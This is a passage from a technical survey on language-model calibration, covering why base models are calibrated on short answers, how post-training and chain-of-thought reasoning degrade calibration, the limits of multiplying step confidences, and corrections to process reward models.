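In the example, a response that starts with "Canberra" always gives the top answer, so g = 1 and the bracket is 0.64. One that starts with "Sydney" never does, so g = 0 and the bracket is 1. One that starts with "It" gives the top answer 70% of the time, so g = 0.7 and the bracket is 0.75. After rescaling, the probability of starting with "Canberra" falls from 0.42 to 0.36, "Sydney" rises from 0.18 to 0.24, and "It" stays at 0.40. The model then makes the remaining adjustment after "It's".

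To do this, the model needs its semantic confidence on the question, which determines w, and the value of g for each possible next token. Both are facts about what the model itself will write, so it can do this without information about which answer is correct.

These predictions should be easy for a short factual answer but may be impossible for a long calculation. In the earlier example, the model's chains of thought end in 12 with probability 0.6 and in 15 with probability 0.4. To make 12 less likely, the model would have to predict at the first word that most of its chains lead to 12, and which opening steps lead there. By the time a chain contains the result, the model gives that result a probability of 0.99 and it is too late to adjust. Chains of thought are useful because they let a model reach answers it could not produce immediately, but this also means the theory gives no reason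 to expect calibration on those answers.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

The full argument has three links:

1. If a model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, the reweightings are easy for it to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a weaker statement: given the model's semantic confidence and the values of g, a small circuit added to the model can carry out any of the reweightings. This shows that a slightly larger model could represent the correction, but not that training would find it.
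2. If a reweighting is easy to learn and would lower the loss, pretraining has already made use of it. This is an assumption.
3. If no reweighting lowers the loss, the model is semantically calibrated. This is the equivalence theorem, which is fully proved.

The middle assumption comes from Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They showed that a predictor is close to calibrated when simple adjustments to its outputs cannot reduce its loss by much, and argued that well-trained networks plausibly meet this condition. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) partly supports this argument. If a small network can detect a pattern in a predictor's errors, adding that network to the predictor produces a somewhat larger network with a lower loss. A network with nearly the lowest loss possible for its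 size can therefore have few such patterns left. This result applies to the best networks of a given size, which ordinary training may not find.

The assumption also fits the difference between language models and the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of classifiers often keep training while test loss rises, as long as the error rate falls. Developers of language models watch the test loss itself and stop before it rises, so their models are less likely to have a large calibration error.

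The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because its questions are chosen to invite common misconceptions. If a model can easily tell trivia questions from mathematics questions, it can be calibrated on each kind separately, instead of only on the mixture.

### Short answers from base models

The theory most directly predicts that base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer without reasoning, however they word the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this prediction on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples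 that led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and measured calibration with a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidences instead of using bins.

The evaluations covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers but doesn't require those answers to be correct. It differs from earlier findings that calibration improved with scale when models answered multiple-choice questions by letter.

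### After post-training

The equivalence theorem depends on cross-entropy or another proper scoring rule. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, also uses cross-entropy, so it should do little harm to calibration. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training, but does not rule it out.

A simple example shows why a reward for correct answers can produce overconfidence. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the problems in some group, and the answer is 12 in 60% of them and 15 in the rest. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives 12 a probability of 0.6. If instead each correct answer earns one point and the model answers 12 with probability p, its average reward is

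0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 1. The model then always answers 12, with a semantic confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 60%.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, for whole responses, a reward for correctness alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response. They trained Qwen3-8B with such a reward and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME. Its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Other rewards can counteract this, such as the one in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), which encourages agreement among samples only where it indicates a correct answer.

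Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. These models had gone through several kinds of training, so the cause can't be identified from these results. A better test compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated when answering in sentences, while the other two were better calibrated.

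This result matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from one family of models, and DPO learns from fixed preference pairs instead of from rewards for newly generated answers. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage to "RL instruction-tuning" in their original abstract, but the conference version refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures", which fits the evidence better.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether the chat format, rather than post-training itself, makes calibration worse. It compared six base models with their post-trained versions on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, using the probabilities of all four option letters. The base models' ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10. Most of the increase came from post-training itself, which raised ECE by an average of 0.13 even when the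 prompt was the same plain text. Adding the chat format raised it by only another 0.03.

### Reasoning and weak majorities

Chain-of-thought reasoning made the calibration of base models much worse on both sets of mathematics problems. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.017 when it answered in a phrase, 0.031 when it answered in a sentence and 0.203 when it answered after a chain of thought. The mathematical content alone therefore doesn't explain the poor calibration, since the same model was well calibrated on the same problems when it answered immediately.

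The base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its chains on every problem, and its wrong answers are scattered over many values. With 50 chains per problem, the right answer is the most common one nearly every time. Accuracy is then close to 100%, semantic confidence is about 0.6, and the ECE is about 0.4.

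A user who samples a single chain from this model gets the right answer 60% of the time, so 0.6 is an accurate probability for that answer. It is too low only as the probability that the most common answer is correct. Anyone who uses agreement as confidence needs to decide whether it describes a single sampled answer or the most common one.

Such a model could reduce its loss by log(0.99/0.6), or 0.50 per problem, by raising the right answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.99. That is about 22 times the gain in the Canberra example. If a model does not make this correction despite the large gain, it probably cannot learn it, because it would have to predict the outcome of a vote among its own chains before writing any of them.

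Post-trained models that wrote chains of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. Accuracy alone explains part of this difference. If a model's most common answer is right on 98% of problems, overconfidence can add at most 0.02 to its ECE, while underconfidence can add much more. Models get more of the harder problems wrong, which leaves more room for overconfidence.

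### Testing self-prediction directly

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how well models could predict their own answers. They used five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each GSM8K question, they sampled 50 answers from each model in each of the three styles. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, to output the final answer immediately. For the chain style, the adapter had to produce the answer the model would have reached by reasoning, without doing the reasoning. In every style, the training target was the model's own distribution of answers, including incorrect ones.

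Calibration error was low for the models whose answers the adapter predicted well. The adapter did badly on all the chain-of-thought cases and on the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration error was high there. A developer could in principle use this test to predict whether a base model will be calibrated on a new task without knowing any correct answers.

The 15 points on the graph are weaker evidence than they appear. Five of them are chain-of-thought cases, so much of the correlation repeats the finding that chains harm calibration. Any other difference between chains and short answers could also produce it. The smallest model's sentences are better evidence, because self-prediction and calibration both failed there without a chain. More such cases, on more question sets, would make a stronger test.

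### Knowing the answer before the chain

Models sometimes have an answer before they reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a test for this on yes/no questions. The test averages a model's activations just before the chain of thought begins, separately for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no". It then uses the difference between the two averages to predict the model's answers to new questions. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) summarizes results by Cox and colleagues in which such predictions had an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Shifting the activations toward the opposite answer changed the final answer in more than half of cases.

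These findings limit the claim that chain-of-thought reasoning breaks calibration. If a base model can predict its answer before it writes the chain, the theory gives no reason to expect the chain to harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested chains only on mathematics, where an answer can be almost any number and is much harder to predict than "yes" or "no". Testing base models with chains on simple yes/no questions would show whether chains harm calibration in themselves or only when the model can't predict its answer.

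On mathematics, *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) found that a model's internal state before the first token can predict whether its chain will succeed. The reweighting requires more than this. The internal state might represent a 60% chance of success but not which opening steps lead to the model's most common answer, in which case the model would have its confidence but not g.

Post-training can also change how well a model's probabilities before it starts reasoning predict whether it will solve a problem. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in different ways on the same mathematics problems. They measured how concentrated each model's probabilities were on a few possible first tokens, and tested whether this predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. The average AUROC over four tests was 0.594 for the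 original model, 0.526 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.320 after reinforcement learning.

An AUROC of 0.320 means that the reinforcement-trained model tended to be more confident about its first token on problems it then failed than on problems it solved. That confidence still carried information, since reversing the ranking would give 0.680. But three of the four tests contain only a few dozen problems each, and first-token confidence may depend more on how a model usually begins a response than on its answer. The result for supervised fine-tuning is a weak reason not to assume that cross-entropy training preserves every useful signal.

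### The direction of the error

The theory explains why calibration can fail, but not whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident, which depends largely on how its wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its chains. If its wrong answers all differ, the right answer wins the vote with a confidence of 0.4. If they are all the same, that wrong answer wins with a confidence of 0.6. Many problems of the first kind make the model underconfident, and many of the second kind make it overconfident.

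Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning made wrong answers match more often and reduced the variety of answers. On 500 competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without it. On AIME problems, the numbers were 143 and 292. If training for long reasoning concentrates errors in this way, it could turn the weak majorities of base models into strong and sometimes wrong ones. However, both modes belong to post-trained models, and nobody has yet traced the change from a base model through each stage of its training.

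### Stated confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether calibrated verbalised confidence could emerge in a similar way. There is little reason to expect it from pretraining, because cross-entropy rewards a model for writing "90%" about as often as people do in similar text, and people's percentages need not match the model's accuracy.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence in the same models. The table gives ECE on MMLU and includes P(True), the model's probability that a proposed answer is true.

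| Model | Base, option letters | Base, P(True) | Base, stated percentage | Post-trained, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

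The comparison with option letters exaggerates how poorly calibrated the stated percentages are. The models rated each of the four options separately, so their percentages did not have to add up to 100. A model that stated 70% for every option would have an ECE of 0.45, because only a quarter of the options are correct. But P(True) also rates each option separately, and its ECE was much lower than that of the stated percentages for every base model, so the base models' probabilities contained a better estimate than the percentages they wrote.

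Stated confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the post-trained model's turn in the conversation to the user's, stated confidence fell by 18 percentage points on average and ECE fell by 0.18, although the answer was just as likely to be correct.

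## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole chain

Perfectly calibrated confidence in every step of a chain of thought is compatible with very different chances that the whole chain is right. This limits what a developer can learn by combining step confidences, instead of producing one confidence for a final answer as all the methods so far do. Combining them looks like a natural way to handle reasoning models because single steps are short and easier to judge than a long solution.

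### Multiplying step confidences

Suppose a chain has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and the model gives each one a confidence of 0.95. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the probability that every step is right is the product of these confidences, 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

Suppose a chain has ten steps, each with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.95. If the errors always occur together, 5% of chains are wrong in every step and the rest are entirely right, so the chain's reliability is 0.95. If the errors never coincide, a different 5% of chains fails at each step, and only 50% of chains are free of mistakes. The step confidences are identical and perfectly calibrated in both cases, so improving their calibration cannot show which case applies. With 20 steps, the chain's reliability can be anywhere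 from 0 to 0.95.

Small errors in step confidence grow over a chain. If a model states 0.98 confidence in each of ten steps that are right 95% of the time, multiplying its stated confidences gives 0.82, while multiplying the actual accuracies gives 0.60. A gap of 0.03 per step becomes one of 0.22 for the chain.

There is a multiplication rule that is always exact, the chain rule of probability:

For a chain of n steps, P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × … × P(step n right | all earlier steps right).

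When errors always occur together, the first factor is 0.95 and the others are 1. When they never coincide, the factors fall from 0.95 to 0.91, and their product is 0.50. The rule requires each step's accuracy among chains with no mistake so far, but ordinary step calibration averages over all chains, including those that have already gone wrong.

Errors in different steps can be dependent simply because some problems are harder than others. Suppose steps are right 99% of the time on half the problems and 91% of the time on the other half, with independent errors within each half. The average step accuracy is 95%, but the share of ten-step chains with no mistake is (0.99¹⁰ + 0.91¹⁰)/2, or about 0.65. A model that stated 0.99 on the easy problems and 0.91 on the hard ones could multiply its step confidences and get a calibrated confidence for the whole chain. A model that stated 0.95 throughout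 would be just as well calibrated on single steps, but its product, about 0.60, would be too low on average.

### How wrong the product can be

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove by example that calibrated confidence in each step does not determine how often the whole chain succeeds. Suppose two steps both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated, but the product is 0.25 and the chain succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the confidences and their product stay the same, but the chain never succeeds.

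For two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the exact relation is

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Longer chains have no such simple formula, because correlations between pairs of steps do not determine the probability that all of them are right. Lin and colleagues therefore derive a bound:

|P(all right) − p₁p₂…pₙ| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + … + |qₙ − pₙ|.

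Here pₖ is the accuracy of step k over all chains, and qₖ is its accuracy among chains with no earlier mistake. In the ten-step example with errors that always coincide, each qₖ is 1, so the bound is 9 × 0.05, or 0.45. The product's actual error is 0.35. When errors never coincide, the bound is 0.17 and the actual error is 0.10.

A developer can estimate both sets of accuracies from chains with labelled steps, so the bound is usable for short chains, but it becomes useless for long ones. In an example with 20 steps that each have a 90% chance of being right, a correlation of only about 0.13 between each step being right and all earlier steps being right pushes the bound above 1, where it rules nothing out. The later qₖ are also hard to estimate, since only about 14% of those chains reach the last step without a mistake.

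### Right steps and right answers

A chain can reach the right answer even if some of its steps are wrong, so the probability that every step is right, even if known exactly, is not the probability that the answer is right. The model may correct a mistake later, as reasoning models often do when they check their work. An uncorrected mistake may not affect the answer, or two errors may cancel out. If 60% of chains contain no mistake and lead to the right answer, and a quarter of the others also reach it, the answer is right with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70.

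The opposite also happens. Every line of a solution can be true without bringing the model any closer to the answer.

One could avoid these complications by counting a step as right if success is still possible after it. Lin and colleagues point out that the whole attempt then succeeds exactly when all its steps are right. But whether a step is right in this sense depends on what would happen later, so nobody can observe it while the model is still working, and estimating it is as hard as the original problem.

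### Overconfidence and dependence measured separately

A product of stated confidences can be wrong because the steps are overconfident, because they are dependent, or both. Lin and colleagues separate the two causes as follows:

overestimate = (product of confidences − product of accuracies) − (P(all right) − product of accuracies).

The first bracket measures miscalibrated steps and the second measures dependence, and the two can have opposite signs. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each with a stated confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.95, and the errors always coincide. The product of confidences is 0.82 but the chain's reliability is 0.95, so the product is too low even though each step is overconfident.

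To measure both effects, Lin and colleagues grouped unrelated arithmetic or trivia questions into chains of four and counted a chain as successful if all four answers were right. A model answered the questions in each chain either in one shared conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers. It was between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains when the product of the four confidences was used as the confidence in the chain.

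Only arithmetic questions in a shared conversation showed a positive correlation between errors, and it was small (0.089). In that condition, overconfidence in single answers raised the product of the four confidences by 0.468, while dependence had an effect of 0.048 in the opposite direction. A fitted function that combined the same confidences without modelling dependence removed most of the error. Overconfidence was the main problem here, although using unrelated questions limited how much dependence could occur.

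Dependence was more noticeable when each step built on earlier ones. The researchers also tested AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions and uses the results to choose the next one. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent might have to find a mug, clean it and put it on a shelf within 50 steps. A planning program calculated how far the agent was from its goal, and a step counted as right if it did not increase that distance.

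For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, multiplying the step accuracies gave a 0.490 probability of completing 20 steps without a mistake, but the measured probability was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the measured probability was 0.274. The product was too low in both cases, as expected when success in one step makes success in the next more likely. At 20 steps, the product's error was 0.132 and the bound on that error was 0.233. At 50 steps, the bound was 0.757, which was too loose to have much practical value.

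In the same runs, taking correct steps was only loosely connected to completing the task. After its first mistake, the Qwen agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal in 60% of cases but completed the task in only 10%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to recover. Task difficulty probably explains some of it too, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes and more failures. The published counts also imply that about 22% of the attempts with no wrong steps failed.

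### Testing forecasts along the way

A model can estimate the chance of eventual success directly instead of combining step confidences, and update the estimate as it works. An agent's trajectory is a single attempt at a task, including all the actions, results and reasoning. Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), a version of ECE for forecasts made during a trajectory. It pairs the forecast at each checkpoint with the final outcome, then computes ECE over all the pairs. If an agent forecasts success with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and then fails, the attempt contributes three pairs, each with an outcome of 0.

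Pooling the checkpoints can hide opposite errors, such as forecasts that are too low early in a task and too high later, so the researchers also report the average forecast minus the success rate for each step. To calculate margins of error, they resample whole trajectories, because forecasts from the same attempt share an outcome and are not independent.

The study compared three forecasts: the probability of success that the agent stated at each step, the product of its stated confidences so far, and a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The baseline was a simple function fitted to other trajectories on the same task. Besides ALFWorld, the tests included HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Agents had at most six steps for each of these questions.

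| Task and model | Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Product | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Step count | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Product | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step count | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
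| | Product | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Step count | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step count predicted success better than stated confidence did on every measure. Successful attempts tend to finish early, so an agent still working at step 40 will probably fail, and a forecast that ignores this is easy to improve on. Llama's stated confidence ranked attempts worse than chance, because it tended to be higher in attempts that failed.

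The HotpotQA results were less one-sided. Most attempts took exactly three steps, so the step count contained little information. Stated confidence ranked attempts slightly better than the step count and was less well calibrated, but neither difference was statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked attempts reliably better than the step count, whose AUROC was 0.495, but the model was badly overconfident, with a TC-ECE of 0.248.

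The TC-ECE comparison favours the step count, because the function that converts it into a forecast was fitted to outcomes, while the model's stated forecasts were not adjusted. Fitting the stated forecasts to outcomes with isotonic regression removed this advantage. For Llama on ALFWorld, this cut the TC-ECE of stated confidence from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only by giving nearly every checkpoint the same low forecast. The AUROC was then 0.498, which is about chance level.

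In all four combinations of model and task, forecasts of success shifted toward overconfidence as the attempt went on. On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated chance of success was 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth. Isotonic regression on all the checkpoints together reduced TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. On ALFWorld, the agents' confidence in single steps was too low throughout, but their late forecasts of success were far too high, so one kind of confidence is a poor guide to the calibration of the other.

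### Process reward models

Developers often use a separate model, called a process reward model (PRM), to judge progress in a chain of thought. A PRM reads a question and a partial solution and scores the partial solution, usually between 0 and 1. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions or to decide which partial solution to continue.

Some process reward models (PRMs) learn from people's judgements of whether each step is right. Others learn from how often a language model reaches the right answer when it completes the same partial solution repeatedly. If 12 of 16 completions are right, for example, the training label is 0.75. A PRM trained this way directly estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so there is no need to multiply step scores together, and its labels already reflect later corrections.

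In practice, process reward models (PRMs) usually overestimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs on partial solutions by six open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It measured the actual chance of success by sampling continuations from the model that had written each partial solution. The PRMs overestimated most for weak models and hard problems.

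One reason is that the process reward model (PRM) has no information about which model will finish the solution. The first line of a solution to an AIME problem may be correct and deserve a high score as a step. But Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems, so its chance of success after that line is still close to zero.

### Correcting a process reward model

Park and colleagues correct the scores for a particular language model:

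1. They take 500 questions from the training part of MATH and sample several solutions to each.
2. They cut each solution off after every step, sample new continuations from that point, and record the share that reach the right answer.
3. They replace the PRM's single output with several, which predict different quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They then train the PRM on the recorded success rates.

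The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the actual success rate should exceed in about nine cases out of ten. For quantile β, the training loss for a prediction r and a measured success rate p is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p).

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes overestimating the rate nine times as much as underestimating it by the same amount. With β = 0.5, it penalizes both errors equally, so the model learns the median.

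The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of scores from one strong process reward model (PRM), before and after correction (using the median). MATH-500 resembles the calibration questions, while the AIME problems are harder.

| Model writing the solutions | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
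| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The correction made a large difference on AIME and often a modest one on MATH-500. On a variant of ECE that counts every bin equally, results for two of the six models got slightly worse on MATH-500. The AIME figures are easier to achieve than they look because these models solve only between 0.4% and 14% of the problems in one attempt, so a corrected PRM can get a low ECE by giving nearly everything a low score. The best figure in the table, 0.004, is for the model that solves almost none of the problems.

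Temperature scaling and isotonic regression worked less well than retraining the process reward model (PRM), especially on AIME. They apply the same function to every score, whereas the retrained PRM can use the question and the partial solution.

Choosing the best of several solutions requires only a good ranking, but deciding how many to sample requires a probability. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, which is 7 for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1. If a process reward model (PRM) estimates p as 0.5 when it is 0.1, sampling would stop after 7 attempts, with only a 52% chance that any of them is right.

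Park and colleagues used this rule with a maximum of 64 samples per question. With the uncorrected PRM, the rule stopped after about one sample, so accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. With the corrected PRM's 10% quantile, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 31% of the maximum on MATH-500 and answered 85.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.4% for the full 64 samples. On AIME, the rule used at least 91% of the maximum for every model, so it saved few samples.

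### Other sources of overestimation

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* by Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divides the error of a process reward model (PRM) into two parts. The first is the PRM's error in predicting how often the model that generated its training labels would succeed. The second is the difference between that model's chance of success and the current model's. For example, a PRM might score a partial solution at 0.80 when the labelling model would succeed from there 75% of the time and the current model 40%. Then 0.05 of the error is the PRM's own and 0.35 comes from the change of model.

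Qiao and colleagues tested this on problems with images. When the labelling model and the current model were the same and the problems were familiar, the errors in the scores centred on zero. When a weaker model continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, even on familiar kinds of problems. These results support their explanation but don't show how much each part of it contributes in other PRMs.

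The method trains several scoring outputs, gives more weight to those that seem reliable for the given partial solution, and then shifts weight towards the lower scores. Its average ECE on four sets of image problems was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard PRM. Favouring lower scores would reduce overestimation whatever its cause, but it does not use information about the current model's capability.

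PRMs also score wrong steps too highly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, 73.1% of the steps are right but only 14.2% of the solutions are. A PRM trained on such labels is trained on far more right steps than wrong ones and tends to accept steps that merely look plausible. In one benchmark, a widely used PRM accepted 95% of right steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones.

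Sampling more solutions helps less when a process reward model (PRM) accepts wrong solutions than when it rejects right ones. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are right, and the PRM accepts all of those and half of the wrong ones. Then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35), or 46%, of the accepted solutions are right. If the PRM gives only a yes or no, an accepted solution picked at random has a 46% chance of being right, however many the model samples. If the PRM instead rejected half of the right solutions and all of the wrong ones, every accepted solution would be right, and the model would just need more samples to find one.

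Agrawal and colleagues train the PRM to score a right step above a wrong one that follows the same partial solution. To get more wrong steps, they take later steps from the same solution and present them too early, such as giving an equation's roots before the simplification that leads to them. This cut the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. The method is meant to improve ranking rather than calibration, since the training loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged, so a developer who wants probabilities would still have to rescale the scores.

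### Predicting a range of success rates

When a process reward model (PRM) predicts a 0.5 chance of success, it can mean that each independent attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, or that the model either always solves the problem or never does, and its score does not distinguish between these cases. In the first case, seven attempts will almost certainly include a right answer. In the second, further attempts do not improve the odds.

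Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, predict the whole distribution of possible success rates. They use conditional optimal transport, which here means learning an increasing function from quantile levels to success rates. The function's shape depends on the PRM's internal activations. A developer can read off any quantile without retraining. Because the function is increasing, the 80% quantile can't come out below the 70% one, as it can when a model predicts each quantile separately.

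With the same strong PRM that Park and colleagues used, the new method usually improved on both the uncorrected scores and a version of quantile regression. But the corrected scores were still poorly calibrated on AIME. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ECE fell from 0.770 to 0.423, and for five of the six models the corrected ECE was between 0.30 and 0.42. Park and colleagues reported an uncorrected ECE of 0.508, rather than 0.770, for the same PRM and language model, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The method also requires a PRM whose scores are already informative. With a weaker PRM, it increased the Brier score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

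### Carrying uncertainty forward

Some methods avoid training a PRM and update a confidence as the chain grows. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, want to stop confident later steps from hiding doubts about earlier ones. Their method uses attention weights to pick out the tokens in each step that are related to the previous step, and averages those tokens' probabilities to get a step confidence qᵢ. It then updates the running confidence pᵢ:

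pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1, and the value after the last step is the confidence in the answer.

The running confidence is a weighted average of the step confidences, so it behaves differently from their product. If every step has a confidence of 0.95, the running confidence stays at 0.95 however many steps there are. The effect of an early low value also fades as steps are added. Suppose the newest step has weight δ = 0.4, and ten steps all have a confidence of 0.95 except the second, which has 0.20. The running confidence drops to 0.65 after the second step but recovers to 0.945 by the tenth, while the product of all ten is 0.13. If every later step depends on the second, 0.945 is far too high for the whole chain.

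Mao and Venkat nevertheless report low calibration errors. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, ECE was 0.036 for Qwen3-8B and 0.051 for Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.101 and 0.095 for the best alternatives. On questions about cause and effect, it was 0.051 for Qwen, better than UQAC's 0.064, but 0.110 for Gemma, worse than UQAC's 0.101. They don't report AUROC, so the low ECEs could come mostly from confidences near the average accuracy. They also tried several values of δ and don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose one.

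A Markov model represents explicitly whether the work has gone wrong. It assumes that a process moves between a few states with fixed probabilities. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Tran-Truong and Le that treats an agent in this way, with success and failure as final states. Suppose that at each step an agent on track finishes successfully with probability 0.2, goes off track with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays on track. Off track, it recovers with probability 0.2, fails for good with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays off track. If a and b are the chances of eventual success from the two states, then

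a = 0.2 + 0.7a + 0.1b,
b = 0.2a + 0.6b.

The solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. If recovery were impossible, a would be only 0.67. The model therefore includes the effect of corrected mistakes, which the product rule leaves out.

Nobody can see directly whether a chain of thought is on track, but a hidden Markov model can infer it from evidence such as token probabilities. Suppose the current chance of being on track is 0.9, and an unusually improbable token appears in 10% of on-track steps and 40% of off-track ones. When one appears, Bayes' rule gives a new chance of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.04), or 0.69. The forecast of success falls from 0.76 to 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.4, or 0.68. Unlike the running average, this update depends on how often improbable tokens accompany real mistakes. A Bayesian network that Donaldson and others proposed in 2026 applies the same idea to systems that look up documents,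 with a hidden variable for whether each stage is correct.

These models need labelled examples to estimate their probabilities, and their assumptions may not hold. A simple Markov model gives an off-track agent the same chance of eventual success at step 5 as at step 45, but on ALFWorld an agent that recovers late may have no steps left to finish. Adding the number of remaining steps to the state would fix that problem. Lin and colleagues did not test any of the learned methods, so it is unclear whether these methods would have predicted success better than the step count did.

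## Whether longer reasoning makes confidence more accurate

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to detect them, so it could make the model's final confidence more accurate or less. Researchers have reported both effects. Most of the evidence suggests that models' stated confidence is more accurate after some reasoning than after none. Reasoning for longer still helps when it leads to more correct answers, as it often does on science questions. On questions about facts the model hasn't learned, extra reasoning tends to raise its confidence without improving its answers.

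### Reasoning models and chat models

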